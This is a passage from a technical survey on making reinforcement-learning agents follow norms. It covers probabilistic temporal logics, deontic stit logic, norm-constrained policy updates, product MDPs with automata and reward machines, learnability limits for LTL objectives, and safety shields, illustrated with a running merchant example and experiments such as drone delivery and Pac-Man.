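Software can check fairly easily whether a fixed policy satisfies such a formula, but finding a policy that satisfies it is much harder. According to *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (2025), no algorithm can solve the general problem if the policy may depend on the whole history, and even restricted versions of PCTL can require policies that use memory and random choices. The paper introduces a smaller language, Continuing PCTL, that still allows nested bounds, and gives an algorithm for finding policies that satisfy its formulas.

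### Obligation from the best action

PCTL can describe what is likely but not what ought to happen. In *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (2022), Shea-Blymyer and Abbas added an obligation operator to it and called the result Expected Act Utilitarian logic (EAU). They extended EAU in *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024). They call the logic "utilitarian" only because it uses numerical utilities, and they do not commit themselves to an ethical theory.

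EAU is a "stit" logic, short for "sees to it that". It unrolls the environment into a tree of moments, each of which is one visit to a state. A history is a complete branch of the tree. The logic identifies an action K with the set of histories that are still possible after the agent takes it. Its formulas are:

A ::= φ | ¬A | A ∧ A | [α cstit: A] | ⊗[α cstit: A]

Here φ is any PCTL formula and α is an agent. The formula [α cstit: A] means that α sees to it that A, which is true if A holds in every history that α's action leaves open. (The "c" stands for Brian Chellas, who studied this notion of agency.) A merchant one move from the market, with one action left, cannot see to it that it arrives, because the move may fail, but it can see to it that it arrives with probability at least 0.9. A PCTL formula inside the operator can express this weaker guarantee.

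The operator ⊗ means "ought". To define it, the logic first gives each action a quality:

Q(K) = Σ Pr(m′ | m) × max Q(K′)

The sum is over the moments m′ that K can lead to from the present moment m, and the maximum is over the actions K′ available at m′. The value of a complete history is its discounted total reward, so the best action in EAU is also the best action in the Markov decision process. An action is optimal at a moment if no other action available at that moment has higher quality. The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal action guarantees A.

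Shea-Blymyer and Abbas illustrate this with a choice between two actions, K₁ and K₂. K₂ leads with equal probability to a history worth 10 or one worth 5, so its quality is 7.5. K₁ leads to a second choice, between K₃ and K₄. K₃ is worth 7 for certain, while K₄ is worth 8 with probability 0.7 and 4 otherwise, which averages 6.8. K₃ is the better of these, so K₁ has quality 7 and K₂ is optimal. The agent ought to see to whatever is true in both of K₂'s histories. It has no duty to bring about the better history, but it ought to see to it that the better history has a probability of at least 0.5.

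If K₃ were worth 10, K₁ would be optimal, but the 2022 definition would not oblige the agent to bring about K₃'s outcome, because the agent could still choose K₄ after K₁. The sundown norm has the same problem, since a merchant that makes a good first move can still waste the afternoon. The 2024 version therefore adds a strategic obligation, ⊗[α s-stit: A], which is true if, for every optimal policy, A holds in every history the policy leaves open. With K₃ worth 10, the agent ought to take K₁ and then K₃.

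In EAU, an agent can always do what it ought to do, and its duties never contradict each other. The conflict in DeoTEL's quarantine example, where a woman is both obliged and forbidden to report, therefore cannot arise. But anything that follows from a duty in EAU is also a duty, so an agent that ought to have a 90% chance of arriving also ought to have an 80% chance, a 70% chance and so on. This brings back the counting problem that DeoTEL avoids.

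### Checking what an agent ought to do

To check whether an agent has a strategic obligation, the 2024 model checker first computes an optimal policy. It then deletes every action that the policy does not use, which leaves a model with chance but no choices. It passes this model and the PCTL formula to the existing program Storm, and the agent has the obligation if the formula is true. The definition refers to all optimal policies, but the checker breaks ties and examines only one. It can therefore report an obligation that another, equally good policy would not fulfil. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas chose this for simplicity and say the algorithm could be modified to check all optimal policies.

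They tested the checker on a model of cartpole, in which a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright. The model was far larger than the merchant's map, with 50,000 states, 15 actions in each state, and more than three million transitions. For the seven formulas with reported times, checking an obligation took 21 to 25 seconds on an ordinary processor. Checking whether any strategy could guarantee the same formula took 47 to 63 seconds, probably because the model used for that check still contained all the actions. The checker needs the transition probabilities, which a model-free learner does not have.

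The contrary-to-duty test described earlier concerned a delivery drone that ought to have at least a 70% chance of reaching a checkpoint. If wind pushes it north instead, it ought to have at least a 60% chance of returning to the start so it can try again.

### Changing a policy to meet an obligation

The optimal policy might not do what the norm requires. The policy-update algorithm in the 2024 paper changes the policy without changing the rewards. It works with policies that give a probability to each action. For each state and action, it computes how the chance of satisfying the norm would change if the agent took that action slightly more often in that state. These numbers form the probability gradient. A second gradient measures how expected reward would change.

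In the main test, a drone carries biohazardous material to a hospital in high wind. Each move succeeds 70% of the time, and otherwise the drone slips in another direction. It gets 10 points at the hospital and loses one point everywhere else. The shortest route crosses a children's playground, and the norm requires the drone to avoid the playground with probability at least 0.75.

| Policy | Chance of avoiding the playground | Expected reward |
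|---|---|---|
| Best for reward | Near 0 | About 142 |
| Following the average of both gradients | Nearly 1 | Just under 110 |
| Alternating between the gradients | About 0.75 | Almost 120 |

The alternating method follows the probability gradient while the chance is below 0.75 and the reward gradient once the chance is above that. It earns more because it settles at the threshold, where the drone may still cross the playground in a quarter of its flights. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas also tried policies on a straight line between the safest policy and the most rewarding one. Among the policies that met the threshold, the safest earned the most.

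The algorithm does not need all 64 entries in the gradient, one for each of the four actions in the 16 states where the drone can act. Using only one entry left the chance of avoiding the playground at 0.01, while using 16 or more raised it to at least 0.75 at every learning rate tested.

In a further test, the agent did not know the rewards in advance. It explored 24 random grids, each with ten coins worth 5 points that it had to avoid with probability above 0.75. During exploration, a shield blocked any action that would break the norm. With the alternating method, the policy's chance of complying without the shield rose towards the threshold and levelled off slightly below it. When the agent followed only the reward gradient, that chance ended up below 0.2 on average, because the shield had kept the agent away from the coins and it had not learned to avoid them itself.

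A norm with an exception caused more trouble. The drone may fly over the playground if it visits the checkpoint, where staff make sure its cargo is safe. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas write this as:

P_≥0.75(◇ playground) → P_≥0.9(◇ checkpoint)

Under this formula, a drone could cross the playground unchecked in 70% of its flights, because the duty to visit the checkpoint begins only at 75%. It could also cross first and visit the checkpoint afterwards. In the experiment, the policy that went to the checkpoint earned less than 40, so the algorithm chose the one that avoided the playground. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas attribute the low figure to the drone's lack of memory. If the policy could change after the visit, the drone could then take the short route, and going to the checkpoint would be better.

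### Improving a policy one state at a time

Makarova and Abbas take a different approach, which uses policies that always choose the same action in the same state. They prefer PCTL to the LTL of earlier work on conflicting norms because it suits chance better, and they leave such conflicts aside. For a norm of the form P_≥λ(φ U ψ), their algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with a policy that satisfies the norm.
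2. In each state, compute the chance of satisfying the norm if the agent takes a given action now and follows the current policy afterwards.
3. Discard the actions for which this chance is below λ.
4. Switch to the remaining action with the highest Q value, if that increases the expected reward.
5. Repeat until no switch helps.

The paper states a theorem that the algorithm ends with a policy that satisfies the norm and cannot be improved by any single permitted switch. The theorem requires known transition probabilities, a compliant starting policy, and no random switches. The main algorithm's formulas have no step limits, so the sundown norm would need a clock in the state.

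The tests used two very small environments. In the four-state environment, the algorithm found the best compliant policy for both norms. In the six-state environment, it stopped at a policy worth 26.03 when the best was worth 78.71, because no single switch led towards the better one. Occasional random switches helped, but the theorem doesn't apply when they are used. For a norm about avoiding a hazard on the way to a goal, the algorithm found the best policy in 42 of 100 runs with the best setting.

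The proof of the theorem has a gap. It assumes that step 3 keeps the policy compliant, but step 2 uses the old policy for everything after the first action. Suppose the merchant earns 10 points for each step it spends in a wood and nothing at the market, and must eventually reach the market with probability at least 0.9. Under the starting policy, the merchant walks straight to the market and always gets there. It would also always get there if it stayed in the wood for one step and then walked, so "stay" passes the test. Staying earns more, so the algorithm switches to it. But under the new policy the merchant stays every time it is in the wood, so it never reaches the market. Since the algorithm accepts only switches that increase the reward, it never switches back.

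A clock would prevent this loop, because the merchant could never be in the same state twice, but the merchant could still break the norm. Suppose the first move leads to the road with probability 0.95 and to a trap otherwise, and the current route from the road always reaches the market. A more rewarding route from the road reaches the market 90% of the time, so it passes a test at λ = 0.9. The chance of reaching the market from home then falls to 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855, which breaks the norm. Recomputing the chance from the starting state under the whole new policy, before accepting each switch, would solve both problems.

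### When the reward is wrong

EAU derives duties from rewards, so a badly chosen reward produces a bad duty. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020), which uses a forerunner of EAU without probabilities, states that whether an action is optimal depends only on the value function, not on which obligations its outcomes satisfy. The policy that earns the drone the most reward almost always crosses the playground, so by the strategic definition the drone ought to see to it that it probably crosses the playground. It cannot also have a duty to avoid the playground, because EAU rules out contradictory duties. If wood is valuable enough that the merchant's best policy is to arrive after dark, the merchant ought to do so.

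Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2022) treat an agent's obligations as a description of what it is trying to achieve. Any choice of rewards contains ethical and social values, whether or not the designer intended them, and the logic makes those values explicit. In their example, the designer of a nurse robot checks that it ought to help patients and is surprised to find that it also ought, at times, to speed away afterwards. A strange obligation like this reveals a bad reward, which the designer can then correct.

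The designer still has to find the strange obligation among the others, and even short formulas can yield more than 100,000 obligations, most of them trivial. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas therefore built a tool that learns from a person's ratings which ones are interesting. In a pilot study, four graduate students rated obligations of an agent in a small grid with a cliff. The tool's suggestions scored 66 out of 100 on average, compared with about 13 for random obligations. Four people are too few to show much, and Shea-Blymyer and Abbas acknowledge that the grid had no ethical content.

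This answer works for diagnosis, but it does not explain how the drone can have a duty to avoid the playground. In the policy-update experiments, that duty comes from the design team's requirements, and the algorithm enforces the corresponding PCTL formula regardless of the rewards. The rewards stay the same, so the revised policy is not optimal, and by the logic's definition the drone still ought to cross.

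Makarova and Abbas try to resolve this with two reward functions, an explicit one that describes the agent's mission and an implicit one that the agent must optimize to fulfil its duty. A bad mission reward would then no longer corrupt the duty. But nobody writes down the implicit function, and Makarova and Abbas suspect that for some PCTL formulas no reward based on single steps would work. Someone would then have to assign a value to each whole history, and would need a logical formula to decide which histories deserve a high value. Makarova and Abbas acknowledge that this is circular and seems to remove the need for a second utility, even though stit logics are supposed to derive obligations from utilities.

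In practice, the norm in their algorithm is a PCTL constraint imposed from outside, much like the LTL compliance specifications. *From Actions to Obligations* (Cignarale, 2026) still derives obligations from utilities, but it uses "expected deontic value", which combines how desirable an action's outcomes are with how likely they are. If someone sets the deontic values independently of the agent's task, a bad task reward cannot change the duty, but mistakes in those values still can.

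The difference between derived and imposed duties matters most after a mistake. Once the merchant has wasted two steps, it can no longer have a 90% chance of arriving in time. A derived duty adjusts, so the merchant now ought to have at most an 85% chance, and nothing in the duty reflects the lost time. An imposed duty still requires 90%, so the designer can see that something has gone wrong. But the designer also needs a second norm for what the merchant should do next.

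## How a formula becomes part of the agent's state

Designers usually impose a norm on a learning agent from outside by attaching a reward or a penalty to it. Suppose the merchant loses 1,000 points if it violates the sundown norm. The reward function R(s, a) has the same limitation as the supervisor's table of violations. It gives the same number for a merchant on the road at sunset whether or not the merchant has been to the market.

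### Rewards that depend on history

A non-Markovian reward decision process replaces the reward function with a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each made up of an LTLf formula and a number. After every step, the agent receives the sum of the numbers whose formulas are true of the trace so far:

R(s₀, a₀, …, s_m, a_m) = Σ rᵢ, over every i for which the trace so far satisfies φᵢ

The task's ordinary rewards fit this form too. A reward for extracting wood in a certain cell becomes a pair whose formula is true whenever the trace so far ends with that action in that cell.

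Q-learning cannot handle such rewards directly, because it keeps one estimate for each state and action, regardless of how the agent reached that state. Neufeld and colleagues therefore rely on two earlier results. Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996) proved that a best policy for an equivalent ordinary MDP gives a best policy for the original process. An equivalent MDP is one whose states, probabilities and rewards correspond to those of the original. Brafman, De Giacomo and Patrizi (2018) proposed a way to build this MDP. Each state has to include the past information needed to evaluate the formulas, which an automaton can track.

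### The automaton for the sundown norm

A deterministic finite automaton has five parts:

⟨Σ, Q, δ, q₀, F⟩

Σ is the set of possible inputs, which here are sets of labels. Q is a finite set of automaton states, and q₀ is the initial state. δ gives the next state for each state and input, and F is the set of final states. The automaton accepts a trace if the automaton is in a final state after the trace's last step. Every LTLf formula has an automaton that accepts exactly the traces that satisfy the formula.

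The sundown norm has the violation specification ◇(at_home ∧ (¬at_market U sundown)), and its automaton needs three states. It starts in "idle", where the merchant has no outstanding duty. In "pending", the merchant still has to get to the market. "Violated" is the only final state. The three labels can combine in eight ways, so each state has eight transitions. The table groups all 24 into seven rows.

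| State | Labels at this step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | `at_home` and `sundown` | Violated |
| Idle | `at_home`, without `sundown` or `at_market` | Pending |
| Idle | Anything else | Idle |
| Pending | `sundown` | Violated |
| Pending | `at_market`, without `sundown` | Idle |
| Pending | Neither `at_market` nor `sundown` | Pending |
| Violated | Anything | Violated |

Here are two runs, one by a merchant who sells in time and one by a merchant who gathers wood for too long:

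| Step | Labels, prompt merchant | State afterwards | Labels, late merchant | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | `at_home` | Pending | `at_home` | Pending |
| 1 | `at_tree` | Pending | `at_tree` | Pending |
| 2 | `at_market` | Idle | `at_tree` | Pending |
| 3 | – | Idle | – | Pending |
| 4 | `sundown` | Idle | `sundown` | Violated |
| 5 | `sundown` | Idle | `at_market`, `sundown` | Violated |

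The late merchant reaches the market at step 5, but this does not undo the violation. The automaton also has the formula's badly chosen trigger, so the prompt merchant would have returned to "pending" by going home at step 3.

### The product MDP

The next step is to pair every state of the environment with every state of the automaton. The result is the product MDP, which is defined as follows for one norm with reward r:

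S′ = S × Q

Pr′((s, q), a, (s′, q′)) = Pr(s, a, s′) if q′ = δ(q, L(s) ∪ {a}), and 0 otherwise

R′((s, q), a) = R(s, a) + r if δ(q, L(s) ∪ {a}) is in F, and R(s, a) otherwise

For the sundown norm, r is −1,000. Because "violated" is permanent in the table above, the merchant would also lose 1,000 points at every later step, so in practice designers reset the automaton after each violation.

The new reward depends only on the present pair and the action, so Q-learning works again, now with separate estimates for the same map cell. Suppose the merchant is at a tree three moves from the market, with four actions left before dark, and each move succeeds with probability 0.9. In "pending", it has a 94.8% chance of arriving in time if it walks on and a 72.9% chance if it stops for wood first. Ignoring discounting, stopping adds about 219 points to the expected penalty, and the wood is worth at most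 150, so the merchant should walk on. In "idle", it has already been to the market, so stopping for wood carries no penalty and earns 50 points. A policy defined on the original states would have to choose the same action in both situations.

The automaton records what has happened but not how much time is left, so if the sun always sets at a fixed step, the environment's states must include a clock.

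A model-free agent does not have to compute Pr′. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) explain in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that a product of this kind can be simulated without knowing any transition probabilities. The program takes a step in the ordinary environment and then updates the automaton. After training, the agent runs the automaton alongside its policy to keep track of which pair it is in.

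Authors differ on when to update the automaton. In Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains* (2018), the automaton takes the labels of the new state as input as soon as the agent arrives there. Neufeld and colleagues update it only once the agent acts, so that the input can include the action.

### The cost in states

With several norms, each state of the product lists the position of every automaton:

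S′ = Q₁ × … × Q_N × S

Each three-state norm therefore triples the number of states. An environment with 1,000 states and five such norms has a product with 1,000 × 3⁵ = 243,000 states, and ten norms would bring it to about 59 million. The agent may never reach many of these. For example, two norms with the same trigger and duty will mostly be pending together. But each state it does reach needs its own estimates, and in a plain table, what the merchant learns about a cell while one norm is pending does not carry over to the same cell when the norm is idle. Neural networks that take the automaton states as inputs can share some of this experience between states.

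The automaton can also be large. Translating an LTLf formula usually takes two stages. The first produces a nondeterministic automaton, which may have several possible next states for the same input. The second makes it deterministic by treating each set of its states as a single state. Each stage can cause exponential growth, so a formula of length n may need on the order of 2^(2^n) states in the worst case, which is more than four billion for n = 5.

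Typical norms are far from this worst case. If the trigger, duty and deadline contain no temporal operators, a punctual obligation needs two states, and a maintenance or achievement obligation needs three. A deadline given as a number of steps needs more, because the automaton has to count. "Return the book within 30 days of a recall" needs 32 states: one for idle, one for violated, and 30 for the countdown. A second recall adds no states, since the earlier deadline still applies. Exponential growth requires a stranger condition, such as "the merchant was at home exactly ten steps before the run ended". Because the run could end at any step, the automaton has to record at which of the last eleven steps the merchant was at home, and this takes 2¹¹ = 2,048 states.

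### Reward machines

A reward machine is a closely related device. Alur and colleagues define it as:

⟨U, u₀, δ_u, δ_r⟩

U is a finite set of machine states, u₀ is the starting state, and δ_u gives the next state, as in an automaton. A reward machine has δ_r, which gives the reward for each step, instead of final states. The sundown automaton becomes a reward machine if the transitions into "violated" from the other two states give a reward of −1,000 and all the rest give 0. The merchant is therefore penalized only once, without any reset.

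A single reward machine can give different rewards for different events, such as 50 points for wood and −1,000 for a violation. With an automaton, each formula has its own final states and reward. The product with the environment works the same way for both.

### Norms without an end

A finite automaton accepts or rejects a trace according to the state it is in when the trace ends, so it cannot be applied to a run that never ends. For LTL over infinite traces, Kasenberg and Scheutz use deterministic Rabin automata. These also have states and transitions, but they have pairs of sets of states, (Fin, Inf), instead of final states. The automaton accepts a run if, for at least one pair, the run visits every state in Fin only finitely often and at least one state in Inf infinitely often.

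For example, the norm "after being at home, go to the market some day" needs two states, "clear" and "owing". Being at home and not at the market leads to "owing", and visiting the market leads to "clear". A single pair is enough, with Fin empty and Inf containing only "clear". This is the sundown automaton without its "violated" state. A merchant who never goes to the market stays in "owing" forever, so a designer has no transition to attach a penalty to.

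Kasenberg and Scheutz form the product as before and look for end components. An end component is a set of states, with some of the actions available there, in which the agent can stay forever and can get from any state to any other. It is accepting if, for some pair, it contains a state from Inf and none from Fin. The highest probability of satisfying the formula is then the highest probability of reaching an accepting end component. They can compute this with a linear program, but only if they know the transition probabilities.

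One of their own examples shows that infinite traces need careful wording. Their household robot must not talk while a person is speaking, which they write as:

□(human → (¬talk U ¬talking))

As in the convoy example, the formula should use "release" instead of "until". With "until", it is false if the person never stops speaking, even if the robot stays silent forever.

### Discounting and the "some day" norm

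One might train a model-free learner to satisfy the "some day" norm by giving it a reward of 1 when it reaches the market. Suppose a road always gets there after 30 steps, while a bridge gets there after 3 steps half the time and otherwise collapses. The road is better by the norm, since its probability of reaching the market is 1 and the bridge's is 0.5. But with a discount factor γ of 0.9, the road is worth 0.9³⁰, or about 0.04, and the bridge is worth 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36, so the learner takes the bridge.

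Raising γ to 0.99 solves the problem here, but Alur and colleagues prove that for a norm of this type, no discounted reward machine chosen without knowing the transition probabilities always ranks the right policy first. For any choice of rewards and γ, some transition probabilities make the right policy so slow that another policy gets a higher discounted return.

The sundown norm mostly avoids this distortion. If the sun always sets at the same step and the merchant triggers the norm only once, at the start, every violation happens at that step, so discounting shrinks every penalty equally. For that norm alone, the policy with the smallest expected penalty also has the smallest chance of a violation. Discounting still shrinks the penalty relative to earlier task rewards.

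Average reward per step over an infinite run is an alternative to discounting. Alur and colleagues show that a reward machine with this measure works for norms of the forms "eventually p" and "always p". The measure is less suitable for "be at the market infinitely often", □◇ at_market. Suppose each step at the market earns one point. A merchant who visits every thousandth step forever satisfies the formula but averages only 0.001. A merchant with a 99% chance of staying at the market forever and a 1% chance of never getting there averages 0.99 in expectation, but is less likely to satisfy the formula.

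Alur and colleagues prove that no single reward machine based only on labels works for this formula in every environment. They leave open whether a different machine could be built for each environment from its states and actions, without using the transition probabilities. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (2024) proves that this is possible for every LTL formula. The machine needs memory, because rewards that ignore earlier actions are not always enough.

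### What an agent can learn from finite data

Even with the right rewards, an agent might need an unlimited amount of experience. The usual standard is "probably approximately correct" (PAC) learning. For a norm, it requires that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent learns a policy whose chance of satisfying the formula is within ε of the best possible, where δ is the permitted chance of failure, not the automaton's transition function. The number of samples may grow only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the same bound must hold in every environment with the same numbers of states and actions.

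Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021), in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, prove that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if it is finitary. A formula is finitary if, for some fixed number H, the first H labels of any trace determine whether the trace satisfies it. For example, "at the market now and at the next step" is finitary, with H = 2.

Their argument uses pairs of environments that a learner cannot tell apart in time. A merchant's version might have a courtyard with two stuck gates. One leads to the market, and the other leads to a pit with no way out. Each push opens a gate with probability p and otherwise changes nothing. A merchant who keeps pushing the correct gate is certain to reach the market some day, however small p is. But until a gate opens during training, the merchant has no evidence about which one is correct and can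 only guess. Yang and colleagues show that the number of samples N must satisfy:

N ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − p)

With δ at 0.1, this comes to 16 samples if p is 0.1, 161 if p is 0.01, and 1,609 if p is 0.001. Since the merchant does not know p, no fixed number of samples is enough. Yang and colleagues extend the argument to every formula that is not finitary.

They also tested published algorithms on the two-gate problem, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. They report that, for one algorithm, the chance of finding a near-optimal policy rose from 0 to 1 as the number of samples grew, but the rise took more samples when p was smaller. Other algorithms gave similar results.

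In concurrent work, Alur and colleagues proved that no algorithm has a PAC guarantee for all safety specifications. They attribute this to a lack of robustness, meaning that the best policy for a slightly inaccurate model can be useless in the real environment. Suppose the merchant has to choose a camp and stay there forever without being attacked. In the first camp, the chance of an attack at each step is 0. In the second it is 0.0001, so an attack is certain to come eventually. An error of 0.0001 in the estimates is therefore enough to make the merchant choose the second camp, which has no chance of success.

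### Deadlines and the limits on learning

A norm with a deadline can still be unlearnable. The compliance specification of the sundown norm, □(at_home → (at_market R ¬sundown)), is not finitary. Every violation becomes final at some step, but there is no fixed limit H on when that step comes, because the sun might set later or the merchant might trigger the norm again. The same is true of "never enter a dangerous area", which has no deadline. Both are safety properties, and the negative half of the theorem applies to both.

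A norm is finitary only if a number of steps fixed in advance is enough to determine whether it was met. "Reach the market within nine steps of the start" is finitary, but "reach the market within nine steps of every visit home" is not, because visits home can continue without limit. Most experiments instead end each episode after a set number of steps. The labels up to that point then determine whether each norm was met, so the positive half of the theorem applies.

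The courtyard shows why a time limit helps. Suppose p is 0.001 and the merchant has 50 pushes. The correct gate then has only a 4.9% chance of opening, so choosing the wrong one lowers the chance of success by at most 4.9 percentage points, and a learner that only has to come within ten points of the best policy can choose either. A gate that opens often enough to matter within 50 pushes also opens often enough for the merchant to learn where it leads. A time limit also makes the camps similar, since the risk of an attack in the worse one is only about 1% over 100 steps.

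Such a guarantee covers only a run of limited length, where "some day" means "by the last step". It may also require a lot of data, because the definition allows the polynomial's constants to depend on the formula.

Yang and colleagues describe other ways around their result. A learner can report how close it can prove its policy is to the best one, although it may be unable to prove anything. It can also use outside knowledge, such as a lower limit on the transition probabilities. If the merchant knows that every gate has at least a one in a hundred chance of opening when pushed, the number of samples it needs is again limited. Another option is to replace the objective with a less demanding one that is similar to LTL. Yang and colleagues put the original restraining bolts in this group and leave open whether such objectives are learnable.

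### Learning in the limit

A weaker goal is for the learner's policies to approach the best one as training continues forever. *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* proves that this is possible for LTL, using the translation to average rewards. More recently, *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) proposes a more general product MDP with a flexible system of rewards and discounts, and reports faster learning on several common test environments.

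Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger result in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, without translating the formula into rewards. They study the problem of reaching a target set of states. Other researchers had already reduced LTL and LTLf objectives to this problem. At each stage k, their algorithm assumes that no transition has a probability below 1/2^k and collects enough samples to find a policy within 1/2^k of the best, with at most a 1/2^k chance of failure. The assumption may be wrong in early stages, but if the smallest transition probability is 0.1, for example, it is correct from stage 4 onward.

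Only finitely many policies always take the same action in the same state, so there is a gap between the best and the next best. Once the permitted error is smaller than this gap, a near-optimal policy must be optimal. If the gap is 0.01, this happens at stage 7. The chances of failure from stage 7 onward add up to at most 1/64, so every policy from then on is optimal with a probability of at least 98%. Whatever the size of the gap, with probability 1 the algorithm produces suboptimal policies at only finitely many stages.

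Palasamudram and colleagues contrast this with a 2025 algorithm by Majumdar and colleagues, whose "regret-free" guarantee for LTL still allows infinitely many suboptimal policies. They also report that their own algorithm found optimal policies quickly on standard benchmarks.

This is all consistent with the theorem of Yang and colleagues. The stage at which the policies become optimal depends on the smallest transition probability and on the gap, neither of which is given to the learner. An engineer who stops training at stage 7 may well have the best policy, but cannot confirm this from the training data alone.

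## Blocking actions that lead to later violations

An agent that learns a norm from penalties has to violate the norm, or come close, before it knows anything about it. A shield can prevent this from the first step of training by blocking actions that would make a violation unavoidable or too likely, even if the violation would come many steps later. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted the idea for learning agents from earlier work on enforcing safety properties in running systems.

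### From a formula to a shield

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the inlet valve is open, one to two litres flow in per second, and up to one litre per second can flow out at any time. The tank must never run dry or overflow. The valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent learns to save energy within these rules.

A designer builds the shield in four steps:

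1. Write the norms as a safety formula and translate it into an automaton. For the tank, the automaton counts the seconds since the valve last moved.
2. Describe the environment in an abstract model, which is a second automaton. It has no probabilities and can leave out anything irrelevant to the norms, such as the heater, but it must allow every sequence of labels that could really occur.
3. Combine the two automata into a game in which the environment picks the next labels and the agent picks an action. Then find the winning region, the set of states from which the agent can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does. To find it, delete every state that violates a norm, then every state from which the environment can force the agent into a deleted one, and repeat until there is nothing left to delete.
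4. In each remaining state, withhold the actions that lead out of the winning region.

The game for the tank has 602 states. The finished shield does not let the valve open when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would then have to stay open for three seconds, in which six litres could flow in and none out. A check for immediate violations would let the valve open, because the tank could overflow only at the end of those three seconds.

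If the model of the environment is correct, the agent never violates the norms. The shield also interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if the modelled environment could then force a violation.

Shields can also enforce deadlines. In the video game Seaquest, a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, which is an achievement obligation. The agent received only images of the screen, while the shield got the depth and oxygen level from the game's simulator. Alshiekh and colleagues report no violations with the shield and no change in the agent's performance.

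### Before or after the agent's choice

A preemptive shield gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield acts after the agent chooses, replacing any unsafe action with a safe one. This second kind also works with an already trained policy, and the agent needs no information about the shield.

Suppose that during training the merchant chooses "extract" and a post-posed shield makes it walk instead. The learner can either penalise "extract" or credit it with the reward that walking earned. Crediting it makes the estimate for "extract" as high as the one for walking, so the merchant might well stop for wood if someone removed the shield. Penalties do not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions either, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training in both cases.

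Penalties also hurt performance in one of their tests, a grid world with a moving opponent. Agents penalized for corrected actions settled on a suboptimal path. The only agent that found the best path received no such penalties. It ranked three actions, and the shield chose the first safe one.

### The sundown norm with a threshold of 0.9

This kind of shield would suit the sundown norm if every move succeeded. The merchant has nine actions and needs six of them for walking, so the shield would allow three idle steps and block the fourth. But each move fails one time in ten, and because the abstract model has no probabilities, it must include the trace in which every move fails. In the game, the environment can therefore always keep the merchant from the market. This puts the starting state outside the winning region, so no shield exists.

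In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) reintroduce probabilities. For each action, they compute the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible afterwards. The simplest shield based on these probabilities would allow an action only if the merchant could still arrive in time with probability at least 0.9. The first idle step leaves a 0.962 probability of arriving in time, so the shield allows it. The second would leave 0.850, so the shield blocks it, at which point the merchant has eight actions left.

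A fixed threshold can leave the agent with nothing to do. Suppose the merchant idles once and its first move then fails. It now has seven actions for six moves, and even walking gives it a chance of only 0.850, so the shield blocks everything. Jansen and colleagues avoid this by comparing each action with the safest one available. An action a is allowed if:

δ × v(a) ≤ min v(a′)

Here v(a) is the chance of a violation described above, and the minimum is over all available actions a′. The shield always allows the safest action. It allows only the safest actions when δ is 1 and blocks nothing when δ is 0.

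Setting δ to 0.9 is much stricter than requiring a 90% chance of arriving. At the start, v is 0.008 for walking and 0.038 for idling. The shield blocks the first idle step because 0.9 × 0.038 is about 0.034, which is greater than 0.008. It would allow that step only if δ were about 0.2 or lower.

Neither rule limits the total risk, because v assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible later, and a merchant that wants wood will not. Under the fixed threshold of 0.9, with the safest action as a fallback when nothing passes, a merchant that idles whenever it may will stop three times if all its moves succeed: at home, four moves from the market, and one move from the market. Each stop passes the test, but the merchant's chance of arriving in time, averaged over all possible outcomes of its moves, is about 0.845.

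Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation likely. They suggest assuming the worst later choices instead of the best, but admit that this may leave no action available. It would leave the merchant none, because the worst later choice is never to go to the market. More recently, *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) addresses how to guarantee a level of safety when outcomes depend on chance.

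### Ten steps ahead in Pac-Man

Jansen and colleagues tested their shield on Pac-Man. They learned how the ghosts move by counting the ghosts' moves in small mazes, and left the food pellets out of the safety model because they do not affect whether a ghost catches Pac-Man. For one maze, this cut the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to 10¹². The shield covered only the next ten steps, because over an unlimited future the chance of being caught is often 1 whatever Pac-Man does, and errors in the learned model add up with each step.

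The results below come from 300 training games with a simple learner that used three features of the game.

| Maze | Ghosts | Games won, no shield | Games won, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 4% | 84% | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 4% | 40% | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 1% | 7% | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0% | 0% | −129 | 340 |

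With three or four ghosts, ten steps were not enough to keep Pac-Man from being surrounded, although the shield still raised its score. Computing the shield for the largest maze took between five and six hours on one processor core.

A short horizon is a particular problem for deadlines. If the market is fifteen moves away, a ten-step calculation doesn't include sunset until ten steps before it, when the merchant can no longer get there in time. The horizon has to be at least as long as the time the agent needs to fulfil its duty.

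In a second test, a forklift had to deliver packages in a warehouse without hitting other vehicles. Shielding only the eight crossings nearest the exit raised its success rate from 16% to 71%, so a shield does not have to cover every state if the designer knows where the danger is.

### Fixing a trained policy

Sometimes a norm appears only after an agent has been trained. For example, a self-driving car might obey every traffic rule and still overtake cyclists at an unsettling speed. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning*, Adam and Eiter (2025) propose a "policy fix" for such cases, to keep the agent working until someone can retrain it.

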